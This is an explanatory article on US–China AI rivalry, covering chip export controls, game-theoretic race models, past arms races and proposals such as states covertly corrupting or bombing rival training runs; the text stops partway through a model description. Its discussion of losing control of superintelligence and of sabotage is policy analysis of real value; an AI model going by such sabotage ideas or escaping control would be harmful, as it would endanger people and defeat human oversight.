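# US–China rivalry and its effect on the speed and safety of AI development

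## The two rivals and the claim about racing

The United States and China are home to the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Americans have spoken of a race between the two countries since 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Many people think the rivalry is harmful because it makes both countries build AI faster and less carefully than they otherwise would, and keeps them from agreeing on rules. Others answer that American companies are mostly competing with each other, and would hurry just as much if China had no AI industry.

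### Who builds the models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the leading American developers. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) lists the strongest Chinese developers as the startups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai and the internet company Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best systems closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them.

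The American lead, measured as the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, is hard to estimate because it changes with every release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 in a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models.

Neither government has taken over the building of frontier models. The US government buys from the companies, promotes them and mostly declines to regulate them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson calls this a conscious decision. He notes that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and that the order President Trump signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. The industry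 also influences the government. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, traces several of Trump's AI appointees to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the defence contractor Scale AI.

In China, the state sets the overall direction for AI and companies decide how to follow it. Beijing's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI used across industry. It does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their US rivals. Transformer puts Z.ai's fundraising at around $2 billion, including its initial public offering, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Brookings' *China is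 running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing on other dimensions, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of what they lack.

They lack chips more than anything else. AI companies need compute, the processing power for training and running models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Ferguson lists plenty of other constraints (electricity, data, capital, a few hundred elite engineers), but one government can't easily take most of those away from another. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, which depend on a small number of lithography machines, and a large share of the chips is made in Taiwan. A country with enough control over that supply chain can cut off a rival. The United States has therefore applied export controls to the most powerful AI chips since 2022, requiring government permission to sell or transfer them abroad.

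US officials think Chinese companies are getting around the controls. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes smuggling cases and accusations of "distillation", in which a company trains its own model to copy a stronger one and so needs less computing power. Another method is remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country's data centre over a network, usually by renting them, without importing anything. A White House official accused Moonshot of using remote access through Thailand to reach illegally obtained Nvidia chips. The Chinese government has pushed back on the allegations, and Moonshot has not responded.

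American companies disagree about selling these chips to China, and their positions tend to follow what they sell. At an event that Axios covered in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such sales were mortgaging America's future. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Both were arguing about how to stay ahead of China, and that shared goal can't, on its own, explain why anyone sells the chips or refuses to.

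### Ten dates

Transformer, the Associated Press and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cover most of the events before the summits. The summit dates come from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

- October 2022: the Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
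- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2024: a congressional commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI; DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- July 2025: the Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under conditions.
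- May 2026: Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Beijing.
- July 2026: Kimi K3 ranks third in the world.
- 25 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up an AI safety channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; a US rule on remote access to chips takes effect.

### Three claims, not one

Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than one would choose if the rival were not there. The definition contains a comparison with a world that nobody can observe, and most of the difficulty comes from that. It also covers several kinds of behaviour, so the popular claim about US–China rivalry is really three causal claims:

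1. Rivalry shortens development time: frontier models arrive sooner than they would have otherwise.
2. Rivalry weakens safety commitments, meaning public promises by a company or state to test, limit, delay or report AI development under stated conditions.
3. Rivalry makes states defect from cooperative norms: they break or refuse a rule in order to gain on others who keep it.

Any one of these could be true without the others. A government might refuse every treaty while its companies develop AI at the same pace they would have chosen without the rivalry. Rivalry might even slow AI development in places, since it led to the chip controls, which are meant to delay China.

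**Development time.** Good evidence for the first claim would be a release that a company brought forward, or a budget that it raised, in response to something a Chinese developer did, when an equally large move by an American competitor would not have had the same effect. Fast progress alone is not evidence for the claim, because people who reject it also agree that progress is fast. The main alternative explanation is competition between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that the race to AGI is in practice mostly between companies with headquarters in the United States. Ferguson counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Another explanation is commercial demand, which would push a company to build better models even if it had no serious competitor anywhere.

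These explanations predict different things. If OpenAI hurries because of Moonshot, it ought to relax a little when Kimi K3 falls from third place to ninth. If it hurries because of Anthropic, the fall should make no difference. (The test is imperfect, since a company may be reacting to where it expects Moonshot to be next year.)

**Safety commitments.** Supporting the second claim requires a particular promise or rule, a change in it, and some reason to think that the people who changed it did so because of China. The first two are fairly easy to find. For the third, there are many quotations from American politicians. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both parties share the attitude that any regulation must avoid hampering the country's ability to outcompete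 China.

The main rival explanation is that companies wanted looser rules anyway, for commercial reasons, and cited China because that argument was the most likely to get them. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The argument predates the AI models it is now used to protect. Mark Zuckerberg used it before the Senate in 2018 when discussing facial recognition, at a time when Facebook was in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. In 2024 a website with funding from Andreessen Horowitz used it against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* treats the race framing as an asset that wins American AI firms the patronage of their government.

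David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, the same day R1 came out, so he can hardly have been responding to the model. A general fear of China may still have influenced the decision, but Sacks's remark doesn't show that it did.

The argument can have an effect even if some of the people making it are insincere. If a senator votes against a testing rule because she fears China, rivalry has weakened safety in that case, whatever the lobbyist who spoke to her wanted. Companies' motives and officials' beliefs are separate questions, so the second claim can be true of officials even if it is false of companies.

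**Cooperative norms.** Ferguson sees little sign of any AI arms control agreement between the two countries, so the third claim is mostly about states refusing rules rather than breaking them. Evidence for it would be a state turning down a rule that it would have accepted if the rival were no threat, or joining one and then cheating. A hostile act that breaks no shared rule, such as a chip ban, doesn't count as defection. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gives a reason to expect refusals. According to VOA (the US broadcaster Voice of America), he thinks that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

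The main rival explanation is domestic politics. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution told TechCentral.ie that there is no consensus in the United States on what to do about AI, if anything. That would hold back an agreement even with a friendly China. He also described a deep suspicion on the Chinese side that talks on restraint are a trap to slow China down, which fits the rivalry explanation. Both explanations often apply to the same event. The Commerce Department's remote-access rule, introduced on the day of the Shenzhen summit, looked like a move against China, but law firms also connect it to domestic politics. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the rule in the context of predictions of intense congressional oversight. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets the department's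 announcement, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, as a sign of a split inside the government.

### A race that people believe in

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished an actual race from talk of a race. Both carry risks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the distinction and held that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

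Whether the US and China are really in a race depends partly on the goal. There are good grounds to doubt that they are racing to AGI or something beyond it. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they take the loosening of American chip controls as a sign that even Washington has not consistently been racing. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which any serious state-led AGI effort would need. But in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground" of global competition. His statement fits a contest over economic and military power better than a race to AGI, but it suggests that Beijing does see some kind of contest.

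The doubters are also less independent of each other than they look. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-wrote the 2018 paper, made the case again in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, and co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article. Rendall and colleagues quote him in support of the same conclusion. He may well be right, but Beijing's deliberations are closed, so everyone is inferring its intentions from public documents, where a secret programme would not appear.

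*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* objects that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. That is true of races in the ordinary sense, but under the definition above, one country can race alone by hurrying because of a rival that is not itself hurrying.

A simple example shows how a government's belief about its rival can start a race. Pacing means deliberately holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government values the outcomes at 3 if both sides pace, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it paces while the other races. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the rival is racing. Pacing is then worth 3(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, so pacing is better whenever *p* is below one half. If an alarming speech raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, the government switches to racing, though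 the rival has changed nothing. The rival then sees that the government is racing, makes the same calculation, and switches too, so the first government's mistaken belief becomes true. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response.

If the 3 and the 2 are swapped, so that racing alone is the best outcome, each side does better by racing, whatever it believes the other will do. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help in it; the parties would need an agreement with penalties and verification, meaning a way for each to check that the other is keeping it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TechCentral.ie that the two countries are in "a prisoner's dilemma at two levels", with labs at one level and states at the other. But he explained that nobody can risk slowing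 down alone as long as they fear that their rivals won't, which sounds more like the first game, where the best choice depends on what each side expects the other to do.

There is some evidence of belief spreading in practice. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that, within days of R1's appearance, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that convinced Americans they were falling behind. The effect on the Chinese side is harder to document. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. The plan's first line describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI, and one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This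 is a single secondhand remark, but it illustrates how American talk of a race can affect the safety debate in China.

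## Arms-race theory and the record of earlier arms races

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He traced it to the lack of a world government that could protect states from one another, which leaves each to arm itself even if none wants to attack.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when preparations for defence look like preparations for attack. A state can protect itself with fortresses without alarming its neighbours, because fortresses can't be used to invade them. When both conditions hold, even defensive measures look threatening to other states.

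Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI because, from outside, a data centre that trains a model for hacking looks much like one that trains a model for hospitals. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, doubts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that visible signals alone could separate the two uses. Experts agree less about whether AI makes attack easier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see a strong attacker's advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon, in the same volume as Brundage, guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional war, since attackers have to cross ground under better-aimed fire.

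### Two games and what they predict

Whether fear alone can ruin cooperation depends on which outcome each side likes best. Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). In the payoffs, higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
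| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 2 instead of 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The earlier example, in which an alarming speech was enough to start a race, was a stag hunt, a game in which each side likes it best when both hold back. The name comes from Rousseau's description of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare.

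| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government prefers racing alone (a payoff of 4) to mutual restraint (3). It will therefore break a promise to slow down even when it is certain that the rival is keeping the same promise, and it will keep racing if the rival drops out. In the stag hunt, a government races only because it fears that the rival will, so it should slow down once it learns that the rival has. Good intelligence about the rival is therefore very useful in the stag hunt.

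A small change to the payoffs turns one game into the other. Suppose a government racing alone has a one-in-three chance of losing control of the AI it builds, an outcome worth 0. Its expected payoff from racing alone falls from the 4 in the first table to about 2.7, which is less than the 3 for pacing together, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. These numbers are made up, but they show how people who agree about China can still disagree about racing if they differ on how large the danger is, and so on which table applies.

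Repeated interaction can also make cooperation possible, because a state that cheats its rival this year risks retaliation the next. In AI, this depends on whether the state that loses the race could still retaliate.

### Decisive advantage and secret cheating

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing to get one:

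1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, the country that comes second loses its independence, which explains the 0 in both tables.

The argument depends most on the second assumption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up. Billions of automated scientists would then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As an illustration, he cites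 the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

Aschenbrenner also uses the assumption to explain why a treaty would fail. The American and Soviet arms cuts of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few dozen more would have gained almost nothing. If both sides had gone down to zero, a few dozen would have meant dominance. He expects an AI treaty to resemble disarmament to zero, because if a few months' lead is decisive, a short secret programme is enough to win, and each side will suspect the other of running one.

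Brundage is more hopeful because training frontier models takes many chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. He admits that knowing where the chips are isn't enough. One country may be operating a data centre inside another, it is hard to check what a chip is computing, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same hardware. But a chip can do only a limited number of operations per second, so if inspectors can account for most of a country's computing, the rest may be too small to matter. Even then, as in earlier arms control, an inspection thorough enough to find cheating may also expose secrets that the inspected side has good reason to keep.

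### Race, sabotage or restraint

**Race to win.** Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He wants the US to lock down its laboratories and build a lead of about two years. It could then use some of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment. A two-month lead would leave no time for this. Once China saw that it had lost, the US would offer to share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for safety rules.

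The plan is weakest in the period before the deal. Rendall and colleagues object that it works only if China watches the United States approach superintelligence without starting a war, and if the US government wants to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes.

China would also have to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the US could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them, and finds two obstacles. A superintelligent America would be much less constrained than today's, so its present good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act later. Its intentions could also change, because new people took office or because the same people grew more ambitious when they could get away with more. Patell and Guest think promises can help if the rival is unsure whether total dominance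 is possible, because a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war. But Aschenbrenner's deal comes when nobody doubts any longer that such dominance is possible.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, expect states to sabotage any rival that gets too close to building superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a superintelligence threatens every other state whether its builder controls it or loses control of it, which gives those states a motive to disable the project. Their measures could escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a training run, openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power, and finally bombing it. Burying data centres to protect them would, they argue, cost too much and add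 years to construction. They think no state will try for a monopoly if all of them understand this. They also want states to build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals don't bomb one that only runs chatbots.

Deterrence of this kind needs a clear line that all sides can recognise. In the Cold War that line was a nuclear attack, whereas for AI it would be a training run that might produce something dangerous, and a government would have to recognise it from outside while it was still going on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at the laboratories would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let a hostile government look in and interfere.

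The attacker also needs a strong motive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists as its first premise that China expects an American superintelligence to oust the Communist Party or end China's standing as a great power. A Chinese leadership that doubted this would have little reason to risk nuclear war over a data centre. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, though they think an obvious intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might change that.

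Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing because the US could lose, the race could cause a war, and the winner could lose control of the AI. They think war becomes more likely because nobody can measure AI well enough to know who is stronger, so two states could enter a crisis both expecting to win. Losing control becomes more likely because racing takes time and money from alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend. They recommend doing that research even without an agreement and giving the results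 away, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

The strongest reply to the case against racing is that slowing down might not improve safety much. Some alignment research requires very capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so delaying the models also delays that research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument fairly before rejecting racing. They concede that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they deny that this is certain and add that a country's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race. Whether racing is warranted therefore depends heavily on what Beijing intends.

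Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that the word "race" misleads people about their own interests. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get there by walking carefully, but if one person runs, perhaps because she thinks someone else is about to, the ice may break under all of them. On this view, running first can be bad for the runner even if she can't trust the others.

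Grace's argument holds if every leader agrees that racing is dangerous. A leader who thinks the danger is small sees an ordinary race, and the least worried leader decides the outcome for everybody. Even a worried leader might race. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

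Fearon thinks that superintelligence would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would need to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them on the way. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. Even a superintelligent AI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. A perfect missile shield wouldn't fully protect the attacker either, because the rival could smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes.

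Fearon argues that economic growth wouldn't help a country much against a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He describes conflict between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can hold out against the side with the better army. He also argues, against people who credit superintelligence with unlimited powers, that if it could brainwash a foreign government, nobody could trust their own government with it, and there would be no point in racing to build it.

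The weakness in this argument is that a state might race, or attack, because it *fears* losing its deterrent. Patell and Guest base their whole paper on perceived threat, though they agree that a decisive advantage may be impossible. Fearon accepts that states would build more weapons to restore their deterrents, and that this could be dangerous as well as expensive. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reaches a similar conclusion: the winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, and if AGI does threaten deterrence, it endangers international security whoever gets it first.

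Fearon's case on the military question seems stronger than Aschenbrenner's, mainly because Aschenbrenner lists things an AI might invent, while Fearon explains how a frightened opponent could respond to them. Even if Fearon is right, governments may not react calmly.

### Four earlier races

The two games predict different behaviour when a fear turns out to be unfounded, and when a state can cheat without getting caught. The Cold War and the years just before it contain examples of both situations.

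**The Manhattan Project.** Fear of Germany started the American bomb programme. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists worried that Germany, home of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, was ahead. In fact, the German army had concluded by early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The American intelligence mission Alsos learned much of this in November 1944 from physicists' papers it found in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he knew there was no German bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its own bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

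The American atomic bomb programme did not slow down when the German threat disappeared, as it would have in a stag hunt. The United States was still fighting Japan, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the programme had already spent nearly two billion dollars. It is unclear which reason counted most. American AI companies might similarly keep up their pace after learning that Chinese developers had fallen behind, and that would not show why they had hurried in the first place.

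The Manhattan Project's record on safety is better than one might expect. In the summer of 1942, when fear of a German bomb was still strong, some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, though this figure deserves some caution because it comes from an interview published in 1959. They date the episode to after Germany's defeat, which is incorrect. Racing didn't stop the physicists from doing calculations to check for a disaster that would have killed them too, though the check took little time and effort.

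**The missile gap.** After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American intelligence at one point thought they might have as many as 500 by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. After satellite photographs showed very few missiles, an American estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four.

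The Kennedy administration still settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now visibly behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962, which many historians see as partly an attempt to make up for its weakness. It then built up its own force over the rest of the decade. A false belief had helped to start an arms race, as the security dilemma predicts, but the race continued after the belief was corrected. By then, contractors, air force generals and members of Congress supported the missile programme.

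The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, and they kept to this through the years when American fear of a missile gap was greatest. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and in the same month that American intelligence dropped its claim of a gap. The agreement therefore lasted nearly three years during a severe race scare, and the scare did not end it.

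**The Soviet bioweapons programme.** President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for its members but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

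This is the clearest support for the worry about secret cheating, though the Soviet motive is uncertain. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders shared that belief, they were in a stag hunt with bad information, and inspections might have reassured both sides. But they were in a prisoner's dilemma if they would have cheated even on an honest partner.

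American restraint lasted because cheating by others did the United States little harm. It had nuclear weapons and didn't need anthrax to deter anyone. The convention also had some value, since Brundage thinks that norms against biological weapons have at least slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists. The American example offers some reassurance about an AI treaty if Fearon is right, but none if Aschenbrenner is right about decisive advantage, because a country that was cheated would then lose everything.

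In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years, and the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Each had feared that the other, protected by such defences, could strike first and survive retaliation. Some American analysts had mistaken the Tallinn system, a Soviet air-defence network, for a missile shield, and this error helped to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one, and both sides checked compliance mainly by satellite.

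The Soviet Union did cheat, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. Unlike the bioweapons programme, the radar couldn't be hidden and wasn't significant enough to change the balance of power, so both sides had time to argue about it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Fearon connects that withdrawal with Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

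The US–Soviet arms agreements did little to restrain what they didn't cover. They limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads. An AI agreement that capped the size of training runs could similarly lead both sides to shift their effort to better algorithms.

The record of earlier arms races shows that hostile powers can cooperate when each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is fatal. But it gives little reason to think that a race stops by itself when the fear behind it proves false.

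### Where AI is different

Governments ran all four of the earlier programmes, whereas private companies build frontier models and compete with each other as well as with China. A government that signs an AI agreement has to bind companies that may not want it, and even a perfect agreement with Beijing would leave OpenAI and Anthropic racing each other. Observers abroad may not see this distinction as clearly. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. Beijing can therefore mistake a release meant to beat a competitor in California for a national effort, and a company's rush to release can worsen the security dilemma without any decision by its government.

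AI also has civilian uses. Giving up missile defences took no product away from anyone, while a limit on AI training would affect medicine, software and much of the stock market. Each side would therefore lose more by holding back, and each can give an innocent explanation for almost anything the other sees it building.

AI capability is also harder to count than missiles. Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos, but the images don't show how capable the models inside a data centre are. Rendall and colleagues add that even direct tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Chips are the best thing for a treaty to count instead, but the same number of chips will produce stronger models as algorithms improve, so any limit would need regular revision.

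The remaining difference favours cooperation. Apart from a brief worry about igniting the atmosphere, nobody thought that building a nuclear bomb would by itself destroy the country that built it. Many researchers think that building superintelligence would do so, and they expect the damage to reach everyone else. If governments come to agree, each will have a selfish reason to want its rival's AI to be safe. There is a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing that information did not weaken the United States militarily. But a technique that makes an AI system more obedient may also make it more useful, so sharing it could help the rival go faster.

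Agreement may also come late. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 came before any comparable crisis between their countries. It is closer to the hotline than to the ABM Treaty, because it gives the two governments a way to talk but does not limit what either builds.

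## Mathematical models of an AI race

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt start from fixed payoffs, but economists and philosophers have also built models that derive them from how capable the rivals are, how much safety work slows them down and how dangerous the technology is. These models can show which conditions lead to a race, but not whether the United States and China meet those conditions.

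### Speed against safety

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), published as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (perfect safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

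A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of a safe win. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Staying behind is better for the laggard only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader picks a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity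 raises the leader's safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. Take two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67 percent. A team that doesn't know the capabilities gains only a slightly better chance of winning from each precaution it drops, so it stops at 0.5. Teams that know they are nearly level keep undercutting each other on safety. A team that knows it has a big lead keeps more precautions, but small leads are more common in this example.

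*Racing to the precipice* also shows that additional teams and greater enmity between teams can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. All these results are limited by the model's assumption that even the most hostile team considers a disaster no worse than losing, which seems wrong for a disaster that kills everybody.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) extended earlier models of the race by letting states delay using a risky technology while they learn more about it. The laggard has the most reason not to wait, since the leader may finish in the meantime. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) re-examined the role of information and found two opposite effects. A state that learns its rival is far ahead or far behind can relax, while one that learns its rival is close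 has more reason to cut corners. On this account, better American intelligence about Chinese AI could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it revealed.

### A safety threshold that moves

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment and observe each other doing so. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace the frontier, and they ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them.

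Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing at full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 regardless of what the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, with a hazard rate λ that may grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms discount future profit at rate *r*.

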